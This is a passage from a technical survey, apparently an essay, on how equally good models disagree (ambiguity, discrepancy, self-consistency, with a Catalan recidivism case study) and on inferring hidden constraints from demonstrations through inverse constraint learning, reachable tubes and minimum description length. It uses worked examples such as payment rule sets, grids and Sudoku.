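Here n is the number of records, |R| is the number of models that are truly near the best, and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 records, 1,000 good models and δ at 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A higher limit does not prove that the gap itself grows, but in experiments on four real datasets, adding noise did widen the gap for trees of a fixed depth. The argument is weak for large datasets. With 100,000 records, the limit is only 0.6 points even at the higher variance, so the analyst has little reason to simplify.

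The third step is a claim about how people behave, but the evidence for it is a simulation. Cross-validation, which tests models on parts of the data held back from training, selected shallower trees as noise increased. Real analysts may not do the same, and Semenova and colleagues themselves observe that practitioners often use complicated models on noisy data.

The falling ratios described earlier support the fourth step, but the proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. It assumes that at every endpoint of every good tree, correct cases outnumber incorrect ones by at least the tolerance times the total number of records. According to the paper, this typically holds in practice, but it can't hold for deep trees. If the best error is 30%, correct cases outnumber incorrect ones by 40% of all records. With a tolerance of 1%, at most 40 endpoints can meet the assumption, and a full tree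 of depth 6 has 64.

For identifying the real constraint, the number of rival models and how much they differ matter more than the share of models that are good. Noise affects the number of rivals directly, because flipping each label with probability ρ multiplies the expected difference between two models' errors by 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 0.25, a rule set that was two points worse than the best becomes one point worse on average, so a tolerance of one point admits it.

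The experiments fit this explanation. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed the good trees of depth 4 each time. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The trees' predictions also grew more varied on most datasets. The two exceptions were probably already noisy.

Many rule sets can fit even without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a wide gap between the classes as a separate cause. If a log has no payments between $5,000 and $50,000, a desk's limit could be anywhere in that range. Every limit in the range fits the recorded payments equally well, but a payment of $20,000 would be over some of those limits and under others.

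### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

The number of good rule sets therefore says little about how often they disagree. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, defined two measures of disagreement with a reference model, usually the most accurate one. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one good model departs from the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single good model departs from it. If h₀ is the reference and h is any model in the Rashomon set, then over n cases

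ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Self-consistency is the probability that two models picked at random give the same output for a single case, so it needs no reference model. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) introduced it for models trained by the same procedure on different samples of data. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) extended it to any finite collection of models.

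The branch-and-bound example shows how the measures differ. The table gives the outputs of its three good rule sets. One of them, "both rules", matches the compliance desk on every payment.

| Payment | New account | Recipient abroad | Both rules | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flag | pass | flag | 1/3 |
| B | flag | pass | flag | 1/3 |
| C | flag | flag | flag | 1 |
| D | pass | flag | flag | 1/3 |
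| E | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| F | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| G | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| H | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| I | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| J | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

With "both rules" as the reference, the new-account rule disagrees only on case D, and the abroad rule disagrees on cases A and B. Ambiguity is 30%, because at least one good rule set disagrees with the reference on each of those three cases. Discrepancy is 20%, because no single good rule set disagrees on more than two. Average self-consistency is 80%.

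The new-account rule tied with "both rules" for the best score, so it could also serve as the reference. Discrepancy would then rise to 30%, because the abroad rule disagrees with the new-account rule on A, B and D. Ambiguity stays at 30% whichever good model is the reference, because when two good models disagree about a case, at least one of them must also disagree with the reference.

Rewording also affects the measures differently. Ganesh and colleagues point out that adding models to a Rashomon set can never lower ambiguity or discrepancy, but it can raise or lower self-consistency. If the collection also included a reworded version of "both rules", average self-consistency would rise from 80% to 85%, even though the rewording adds no information about the desk.

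All three measures also depend on which cases are used. Every one of the 32 Sudoku rule sets permits both example grids, so on the recorded data ambiguity is zero and self-consistency is perfect. Across all 288 valid grids, with the true rules as the reference, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 83%. Rival rule sets can therefore look almost identical on a log that contains only demonstrations, even when they differ on other cases.

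*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) measures how widely good models differ in the probabilities they assign to a single case, on a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to the number of possible outputs.

### Recidivism predictions in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It scores inmates on 43 features, such as level of education and age at the start of criminal activity. Prison staff use the results in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

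Singh and Castillo built a dataset by turning the legal definition of recidivism into a program. It checks whether a person committed a new crime within five years of release and returned to prison to serve a sentence for it. Researchers at the Catalan justice department corrected the program until its labels matched theirs. The data cover 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, of which 39% ended in recidivism. The models were trained on 10,135 earlier releases and tested on 1,881 from 2019.

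The models were point systems, which are similar to rule sets. Each feature added a whole number of points, and a total above a threshold predicted recidivism. No feature could subtract points, so a worse indicator could never lower someone's predicted risk.

A solver searched for the most accurate point system from ten random starts, spending four hours on each. A second search then looked for systems within a set tolerance of each result, minimizing differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Neither search ran long enough to prove its answer was the best. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the combined runs produced 78 models.

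The first search produced point systems about as accurate as CatBoost, a much more complex method. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and the accuracy for people who did not) was 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost and 55.3% for the existing tool.

Singh and Castillo also worked out how low self-consistency could possibly be. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given average error, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. This gives

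average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − t(1 − t)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and t is the fractional part of μ. In the payments example, the three rule sets make three mistakes between them over ten payments, so μ and t are both 0.3 and the lower limit is 80%. The actual figure is also 80%, because no two rule sets make a mistake on the same payment.

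The Catalan models agreed far more than their accuracy required. Their average self-consistency was 91%, while 78 models with an accuracy of 65%, roughly that of the point systems from the first search, could have averaged as low as 54%. All 78 models gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people, and most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold. The models still assigned quite different points to the features, so their agreement does little to show which features should count.

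Singh and Castillo conclude that disagreement was limited, but for about 30% of the people concerned, or some 560, the prediction depended on which of the 78 models the prison service used. Since the overall average was 91%, self-consistency in this group must have been around 70%, which is equivalent to a split of 64 models to 14. When the chosen model labelled someone a likely reoffender, a dozen or more similarly accurate models often predicted the opposite.

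The real number of affected people is probably higher. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that they did not check for each person whether some acceptable model outside the pool would reverse the prediction. As a remedy, they propose giving each person the lowest score from any model in the pool.

### Why samples can miss disagreement

Marx and colleagues did make that check, using data on rearrests in the United States. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the person's prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of one point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. They also trained 1,100 models in the usual way, varying only the penalties that keep a model simple. In this sample, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%.

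Ordinary training searches for accurate models, not for models that treat a particular person differently, so a sample of trained models can reveal disagreement but can't rule it out. Singh and Castillo contrast their results with the substantial disagreement that earlier work found on COMPAS. But their 30% figure for the Catalan data also comes from a sample of trained models, so the closer comparison is with the 10% from Marx and colleagues' sample. The datasets and searches differ too much to rank the two cases, but the Catalan figure is hardly evidence of unusually mild disagreement.

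Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Across eight recidivism datasets, Marx and colleagues found that ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% at the one-point tolerance. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people.

The way analysts generate a sample matters as much as its size. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On the three datasets that didn't consist of photographs, varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the other sources did, but those networks disagreed more. So a larger Rashomon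 set can contain less disagreement than a smaller one produced by a different procedure.

Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, found a similar pattern in two packages that automatically try many kinds of model. Across 28 datasets, AutoGluon produced larger sets of good models than H2O, but H2O's models had higher ambiguity and discrepancy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experimenters capped H2O at 20 models, which probably explains part of the difference in set size. The cap is less likely to explain H2O's higher ambiguity, since removing models from a set can't raise its ambiguity.

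### Why a loose tolerance exaggerates disagreement

Within any one collection of models, raising the tolerance never reduces ambiguity. Apicella and colleagues tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ambiguity levelled off at about 50% at moderate tolerances. Woźnica and colleagues also saw their measures grow and then stabilise. A plateau is only weak evidence that a sample has captured all the disagreement, because the procedure that generated the sample may be unable to produce more varied models.

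A higher tolerance can also raise ambiguity by admitting weak models. In the payments example, raising the ceiling on error plus penalty from 0.3 to 0.4 admits the empty rule set, which flags nothing. Ambiguity then rises from 30% to 40%. The newly ambiguous case is payment C, which the desk and all three original good rule sets flagged.

At their loosest setting, Woźnica and colleagues accept models that score up to 25% below the best. Their main score measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. AutoGluon's best models averaged 0.86, so this setting would admit models scoring about 0.64. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that ambiguity and discrepancy also vary considerably with the score used to define a good model.

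Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would perform best in actual use. The right width depends on the amount of data. On average, a pair of the Catalan models disagreed on 9% of people. In a test of 1,881 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference in accuracy of up to about 1.4 percentage points between two such models. A tolerance of one point is therefore reasonable for a test of this size, while five points, the highest that Singh and Castillo tried, would include models that are detectably worse. With a hundred times as many people, the margin would shrink to about 0.14 points, and a tolerance of one point would be too wide.

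## What can demonstrations reveal about a hidden constraint?

A log of demonstrations contains only permitted behaviour, so on its own it can never rule out a constraint that is too loose, as the two Sudoku grids showed. The prison records from Catalonia, by contrast, cover both people who reoffended and people who did not, so we can check a model against them for both false positives and false negatives.

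Demonstrators usually have a goal, though, which gives the learner a second source of evidence. If a driver who is late for a meeting takes the long route, something probably ruled out the short one. Inverse constraint learning uses this idea to infer a constraint from the behaviour of people or programs pursuing a goal. Most of the work on it comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible.

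### Where a constraint leaves a trace

A constraint changes a demonstrator's behaviour only where the demonstrator would otherwise break it. A driver who likes to cruise at 80 km/h drives the same way whether the limit is 100, 120 or absent. A driver in a hurry who stays at exactly 100 on an empty road reveals the limit.

Optimisation theory makes this precise. Write the constraint as c(x) ≤ 0, where x is the behaviour. For a speed limit of 100, c(x) is the speed minus 100. Under mild conditions, the best permitted behaviour comes with a number λ ≥ 0, which measures how much the demonstrator would gain from a slightly looser limit, and

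λ × c(x) = 0

At 80 km/h, c(x) is −20, so λ must be zero and the behaviour carries no information about the limit. λ can be positive only at the limit, where c(x) is zero.

This equation is one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use these conditions to train a neural network that represents the constraint. Their program also uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then simulates nearby alternatives that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator didn't choose these alternatives, the program treats them as examples of violations, so no one has to collect data from real violations.

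A constraint can shape every movement in a demonstration without being identifiable from it. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) points out that one trajectory often fits several types of constraint, such as a sliding joint and a hinge. For example, a handle pulled a few centimetres moves in a nearly straight line whether it belongs to a drawer or a wide cupboard door.

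### A detour on a 3×3 grid

Suppose a demonstrator moves one cell at a time (up, down, left or right) and wants to get from S to G in as few moves as possible. The demonstrator takes the route marked with o:

```
.  .  .
o  o  o
S  .  G
```

The demonstrated route takes four moves, while the direct route through the bottom-middle cell takes two. The five cells on the demonstrated route are permitted, which leaves four unknown cells. A learner who ignored the goal would have 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of forbidden cells.

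Knowing that the demonstrator wanted to use the fewest moves narrows the possible sets of forbidden cells to eight. The demonstrator would have taken the direct route if it were allowed, and the bottom-middle cell is the only doubtful cell on that route, so it must be forbidden. Any route through a top cell takes at least six moves, so the demonstrator would have avoided the top cells whether or not they were forbidden. Each of the three could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible sets.

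A single trip from top-left to top-right would reduce the eight rule sets to one, whereas repeating the earlier trip a thousand times would not eliminate any. If the demonstrator goes straight across, all three top cells are permitted. If the demonstrator detours through the middle row, the top-middle cell must be forbidden and the two top corners are permitted. Because the choice of trips matters so much, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a program that picks informative start and goal points itself.

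### Forbidden or just expensive?

A dislike of mud could also explain the detour. Suppose each move carries a penalty of 1 and the bottom-middle cell is muddy, which adds a penalty of p. The direct route then has a total penalty of 2 + p, and the detour has a total of 4. If p is at least 2, the detour is at least as good, so the demonstration also fits someone who is free to go anywhere but dislikes mud.

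The two explanations can predict different routes when the detour gets longer. If a fallen tree blocks the centre cell, the shortest way round takes six moves. A demonstrator with an extra penalty of 3 for mud would walk through it for a total of 5, while a demonstrator obeying a prohibition would go round. With an extra penalty of 10, both would still go round.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward and must infer only the constraint.

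This assumption removes the ambiguity by stipulation, so any mistake in it ends up in the learned constraint. Suppose the demonstrator took the middle row to water a plant in the centre cell. A learner who assumed that only the number of moves mattered would wrongly conclude that the bottom-middle cell was forbidden. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, likewise warn that a robot's learned constraint will be too cautious if experts depart from the assumed goal for reasons other than safety. The problem is likely to be worse for institutions, whose goals are harder to write down. If a type of payment never appears in a bank's log, it may be because the compliance desk would block it or because no customer wanted to make it.

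### Marking only what must be forbidden

When several constraints fit, a cautious learner can report only what they have in common. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, do this for a space divided into cells. For each demonstration, their program samples cheaper routes that the robot could physically have taken. If the demonstration was the best permitted route, every cheaper one must break the unknown constraint somewhere. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The evidence then takes two forms:

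- the sum of O(z) over the cells of a demonstration is 0
- the sum of O(z) over the cells of a cheaper route is at least 1

To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the program assumes it is safe and searches for an assignment that satisfies all these conditions. If none exists, the cell is certainly unsafe. This takes one search per cell, so the program never has to list every possible constraint.

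Chou and colleagues tested how much the shorter routes help on a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where the demonstrators could also move diagonally and wanted the shortest path. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sets of unsafe cells are possible. The table shows how many still fit after each demonstration.

| Evidence used | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
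| Demonstrated cells and cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. Six of them must be unsafe, along with at least one of the other two, which leaves three possible sets of unsafe cells. More demonstrations would not help, because no shortcut passes through just one of the two doubtful cells.

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, a learner can use demonstrations to prove a state unsafe only if that state lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. The proof requires a shortcut on which every other state is known to be safe, but a shortcut through the middle of a large unsafe region also passes through unsafe states near its edge. If a walker goes round a lake, for example, the water near the shore is enough to explain the detour, so the walk provides no evidence about whether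 the lake has an island in the middle.

The method can also allow for imperfect demonstrators. If a demonstration may cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted route, an alternative must be a violation only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the 3×3 grid with δ = 1, this threshold is 4/2 = 2 moves. The direct route takes exactly two moves, so it no longer has to be a violation, and all 16 sets fit again. A learner who allows for even moderately careless demonstrators may therefore learn very little.

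*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with shapes such as boxes. Its program sorts each state into guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or unsure, depending on whether all the constraints that fit the demonstrations agree about it. The choice of shapes lets the program draw conclusions about places that no demonstrator visited. In the 3×3 grid, suppose the forbidden region has to be a single rectangle. Any larger rectangle that contains the bottom-middle cell also contains a cell on the demonstrated route, so the forbidden region must be that cell alone. The program would then label the whole top row guaranteed safe, although no demonstrator has visited it. If the region can consist of up to two rectangles, seven of the eight sets fit, and with up to three, all eight do.

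The guarantee holds only if the analyst allows enough shapes. The 2019 paper acknowledges that data alone can't show how many are enough, because the demonstrations may never touch part of the constraint.

### A game between two players

Many newer methods return a single constraint. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set up the search as a game. The policy player looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward under the current candidate constraint. The constraint player then picks a constraint c that penalises this policy as heavily as possible compared with the expert's, which means maximising

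J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

where π is the learner's policy, π_E is the expert's, and J is the expected total cost under c. The two players take turns until the learner does about as well as the expert.

On the 3×3 grid, the policy player starts with no constraint and takes the direct route. The expert avoided only one cell on this route, the bottom-middle one, so the constraint player penalises it. The policy player now needs four moves and can take the expert's route. The game ends with only that cell forbidden, which is the smallest of the eight sets.

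Many programs reward the learner for varied behaviour, which produces the opposite result. The learner visits every reachable cell some of the time, so the constraint player gains by penalising every cell that the expert missed. The game ends with the largest of the eight sets, which forbids the bottom-middle cell and the entire top row. Other programs break the tie by picking the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. The evidence is the same each time, so the result depends on a choice in the training method.

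Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling demonstrations from several tasks that share one constraint, since experts often cross an area in one task that they had no reason to visit in another. They tested this in a simulated maze with ten tasks. With data from a single task, the program learned nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining all ten also failed. When the program learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it recovered most of the maze.

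The mathematical guarantees concern the learner's behaviour and can hold even when the learned constraint is not the true one. After enough rounds on one task, a learner that plans under the best of the learned constraints earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. With enough tasks, a similar guarantee holds on average for new tasks of the same kind. In one experiment with deliberately noisy experts, the program did not recover the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe.

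Kim and colleagues also give a condition, which they call strong, for recovering the constraint itself. It requires as many different optimal expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each must reach the constraint's limit. Nine cells with four moves each would require 36 expert policies. Their lemma slightly overstates the result when it concludes that the costs are then known up to scale. The shares of time that a policy spends on each action always add up to one, so adding the same amount to every cost would also pass the lemma's test, and the experts reveal at best which policies are allowed.

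That would be enough for someone who only cares about permitted behaviour. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) deals with a similar ambiguity. Doubling every cost and the limit on total cost permits exactly the same behaviour, so the paper fixes the limit in advance.

A hidden constraint is much easier to recover if the analyst already knows what it is about. When Kim and colleagues gave the program only a simulated robot's speed and set it to search for a threshold, it found the true speed limit from a single task.

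### Obstacles and points of no return

Even with ideal demonstrations, the learned constraint can differ from the one the demonstrator had in mind. For example, suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the wall it has not yet crashed but can no longer stop in time.

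Safety engineers distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit the wall. The backward reachable tube contains those states plus every state from which worst-case disturbances, such as wind, would make the car hit the wall whatever the driver does. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning tends to recover the tube rather than the failure set.

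The first step is to prove a lemma that an expert who avoids the failure set has the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. A policy that reliably avoids the wall can never enter the tube, because avoiding the wall is no longer guaranteed from there. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the wall, because the tube includes the wall. The two constraints therefore permit the same policies, so no number of demonstrations with this car could distinguish them.

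Their theorem describes which of the two an idealised learner returns. The learner begins with no constraint and visits every state some of the time. A classifier then compares the learner's visits with the expert's and gives each state s the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often each of them visits s. The expert never enters the tube, so ρ_expert is zero there and the score is infinite. Everywhere else the expert visits at least occasionally, so the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

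This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the expert visits every state outside the tube. Under that assumption, the states that the expert never visits are the tube by definition, and the learner doesn't need to know the expert's goal. But if the expert misses some safe states, the same formula marks those as unsafe too. On the 3×3 grid, it would give an infinite score to all four unvisited cells. Qadri and colleagues concede that a single expert is unlikely to visit every state outside the tube, and they rely on many tasks to cover the rest.

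Qadri and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car that had to get around a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at 0.6 units per second by default, and disturbances could push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could reverse at 0.9. A sluggish version could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at just 0.1, and a push towards the obstacle could easily overpower it. It also turned more slowly. For each version, they trained experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected demonstrations from about 200 tasks, and applied Kim and colleagues' method to the demonstrations.

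The true tube and the learned constraint were both close to the obstacle for the agile car and clearly larger than it for the sluggish car. The evidence that the learned constraint matches the tube is mainly that their plots look alike, because the chart of accuracy scores is labeled as a comparison with the obstacle, not the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations did not cover. They also observe that earlier studies often used agile robots, which would explain why researchers had the impression that these methods recover the obstacle.

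The tube is sometimes the more useful answer. Yang and Sibai train safety filters, which override a robot's dangerous commands. A filter has to step in before a crash becomes inevitable, so they use inverse constraint learning to find the tube on purpose.

### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

The difference between the wall and the tube matters when the vehicle changes. Suppose a truck slows by only 2.5 metres per second each second, so it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A constraint learned from truck drivers would keep a car travelling at that speed at least 80 metres from the wall, although the car could stop in 40. Qadri and colleagues point out that a constraint learned from a less agile vehicle is too restrictive for a more agile one.

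They also argue that a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle, such as a car, can be too cautious for a sluggish one, such as a truck, but this appears to be a mistake. Suppose the truck can do nothing that the car can't. If the truck can still avoid the wall, the car could avoid it from the same state, so the truck is outside the car's tube (the set of states from which the car can't avoid the wall). A truck that accounts for its own brakes when planning ahead can therefore obey the car's constraint without giving up any safe option.

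The main danger is that someone uses the learned constraint as a warning line and does no planning. At 20 metres per second, an alarm set for the car would go off 40 metres from the wall, but the truck would need to start braking 80 metres from it. Qadri and colleagues work out these transfers mathematically and do not simulate them.

The two diagonal rules in Sudoku were similarly equivalent until someone dropped the column rule. Here the equivalence depends on the vehicle, which is easy to overlook because the constraint's wording doesn't mention it. Demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently could help distinguish the wall from the tube.

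### Constraints on the order of events

Some constraints depend on history, such as "stay away from blue until you have reached green". *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such constraints as formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. People can read these formulas, so this method is closer to rule learning than the neural networks above are.

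The method uses the same two-player game. The constraint player is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of formulas and keeps the best. A formula scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learner's earlier paths that it rejects. When choosing which formulas to breed from, the algorithm also penalizes length. The policy player then trains a robot to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the winning formula.

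Cho and colleagues mostly evaluate the trained robot's behaviour, measuring how often and how badly it breaks the true formula and how much reward it earns. Their method had the fewest and mildest violations of the six they compared, and its rewards were close to the experts'. Two of the other methods also earned high rewards on the wiping and peg tasks, but only by ignoring the constraint. In new environments, the other methods broke the true formula in more than 85.9% of runs, with one exception. The new method also had a high rate, 63.3%, on one task, in which a gripper inserts a peg into a tilted hole. A robot can break the true formula because the learned formula is wrong or because training did not make the robot obey it, and these figures do not separate the two.

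Cho and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to checking the formulas. For one example formula per task, they took 1,000 of the robot's paths that obeyed the learned formula and counted how many violated the true one.

| Task | What the true formula requires | Paths that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
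| Wiping | press firmly from the start point on, with no contact before it | 0% |
| Peg insertion | keep contact with the hole and the gripper during the tilt | 11.2% |

Cho and colleagues describe the learned formulas as similar to the true ones with variations in syntax, but some of the differences affect which paths are allowed. For example, the learned formula for the second navigation task has the form "(…) until red". In temporal logic, an "until" formula is satisfied immediately if its second part is already true, so a robot that starts at red would satisfy the learned formula without going to green or blue.

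The test also detects only paths that the learned formula wrongly allows, not paths that it wrongly forbids. In the wiping task, the true formula requires a contact force above 1.6, while the learned one requires more than 1.661. A robot that pressed steadily with a force of 1.63 would obey the true formula but break the learned one, even though the table shows a perfect 0%. A formula that allowed nothing except the demonstrations would also score 0%. A low reward would often expose such a formula, but might not if the demonstrations already earned nearly the highest possible reward.

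Judging a constraint by the behaviour it produces is standard in the field. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests that measure how often the trained policy violates the true constraint and how much reward it collects before the first violation. Both measures are sensible if the aim is a safe robot, but they can hide the differences between rules that matter for identifying which one the demonstrator followed.

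Experimenters who set a constraint themselves can compare it directly with the inferred one. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) does this for robots that infer a partner's physical limits. With two mobile robot arms, the mismatch between the inferred and true limits fell from 19% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. Part of this success came from watching both robots, because the demonstrating robot adjusted to its partner's limits in ways that revealed information the partner's own movements did not.

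### Describing the whole set of feasible constraints

A method can try to describe all the constraints that fit the demonstrations instead of choosing one. The benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues includes a program that estimates a probability distribution over constraints, with a separate distribution for how permissible each action is in each state.

Giving each action a separate probability captures doubt about that action but not how the actions are related. In the 5×5 grid, three rule sets remained possible: one doubtful cell was unsafe, the other was, or both were. If all three are equally likely, each cell is unsafe with probability 2/3. Treating these probabilities as independent gives a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance that both cells are safe, which the demonstrations have already ruled out.

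Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, aim to recover a feasible set of constraints because demonstrations can't single one out. They start from the expert's whole policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state where a permitted action exists. For each action a in state s, they calculate the advantage A(s, a), which is how much extra reward the expert would get by taking that action once and then carrying on as usual. If the constraint tolerates no violations, a cost function c belongs to the feasible set when

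c(s, a) > 0 if the expert never takes a in s and A(s, a) > 0

c(s, a) = 0 otherwise

In practice, the learner has to estimate both the expert's policy and how the environment responds to actions. Yue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in the estimated costs that shrinks as these two estimates improve, and use it to decide what the learner should explore next.

All constraints in the feasible set forbid the same actions and differ only in the size of the cost they attach to each one. This is because Yue and colleagues admit only minimal constraints, which forbid no more than is needed to explain the expert's behaviour. On the 3×3 grid, entering the bottom-middle cell would save two moves, so it has to be forbidden. Going through the top row would save nothing, so every feasible constraint leaves it open. The definition excludes the other seven sets without further evidence, even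 though they explain the detour equally well. For example, a demonstrator barred from the entire top row would have taken the same route.

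## Is the shortest or most likely rule set the intended one?

Yue and colleagues break the tie between equally accurate rule sets by definition. Most other learners choose either the shortest rule set that fits or the one that makes the recorded examples most probable. On a log of permitted behaviour, these two preferences give opposite results, because the shortest rule set has no rules and the one that makes the examples most probable forbids everything that isn't in the log.

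### The size principle

Suppose a newspaper picks each day's solved 4×4 Sudoku at random from all the grids its rules permit. Under the ordinary rules, each grid has a 1 in 288 chance. If the newspaper also enforces the diagonal rule, only 48 grids are possible, so each has a 1 in 48 chance. A grid with four different numbers on its main diagonal is therefore 288/48 = 6 times as probable under the diagonal rule, and two such grids are 36 times as probable. Psychologists call this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit a set of random examples, the one that permits the fewest cases makes those examples most probable.

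A learner can offset this with a prior, which is the probability it gives each rule set before seeing any data. Suppose the prior makes the version with the extra diagonal rule 100 times less probable than ordinary Sudoku. After two grids, the diagonal version is still less probable, at odds of 36 to 100, but after three the odds are 216 to 100 in its favor, which gives it a probability of 68% if these are the only two candidates.

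Three random grids from ordinary Sudoku would all satisfy the diagonal rule only once in 216 tries, so this mistake is rare for any one rule. It is more likely when there are many candidate rules. Among 216 spurious rules that each hold in one grid out of six, about one would hold in all three grids by chance.

Without a prior, nothing limits the preference for narrow rules. A rule set that permits only the two recorded grids gives each a probability of 1/2. The pair is then 576 times as likely as under the diagonal version and 20,736 times as likely as under the true rules.

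### Paying for rules in bits

The minimum description length principle puts length and probability on one scale. *Seqret* (2025), a method for finding rules in sequences of events, uses it to choose the model M with the lowest

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D once the model is known. An example with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a narrower rule set makes the data cheaper to write down. A prior penalty of 100 corresponds to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

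The table charges 6.6 bits for every rule and adds the cost of two or three grids that satisfy the diagonal rule.

| Rule set | Bits for the rules | Bits per grid | Total, two grids | Total, three grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 32.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| rows, columns | 13.3 | 9.2 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| rows, columns, blocks | 19.9 | 8.2 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| rows, columns, blocks, main diagonal | 26.6 | 5.6 | 37.7 | 43.3 |
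| rows, columns, main diagonal | 19.9 | 5.6 | 31.1 | 36.7 |

The empty rule set had the lowest total when the total counted only errors and length, but its total is now far above the lowest. As before, adding the diagonal rule to ordinary Sudoku increases the total after two grids and reduces it after three. But a learner comparing every rule set would already prefer "rows, columns, main diagonal" after two grids, because it has the lowest total. Replacing the block rule with the diagonal rule keeps the number of rules the same and makes each grid six times as probable. As long as every rule carries the same penalty, no penalty of any size can give the true rules the lowest total on these grids.

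The learner recovers once it sees a grid with a repeated number on its diagonal. Even then, the block rule only halves the permitted grids, from 576 to 288. This saves one bit per grid, so it takes seven grids to offset the rule's 6.6 bits.

### When the examples are not random draws

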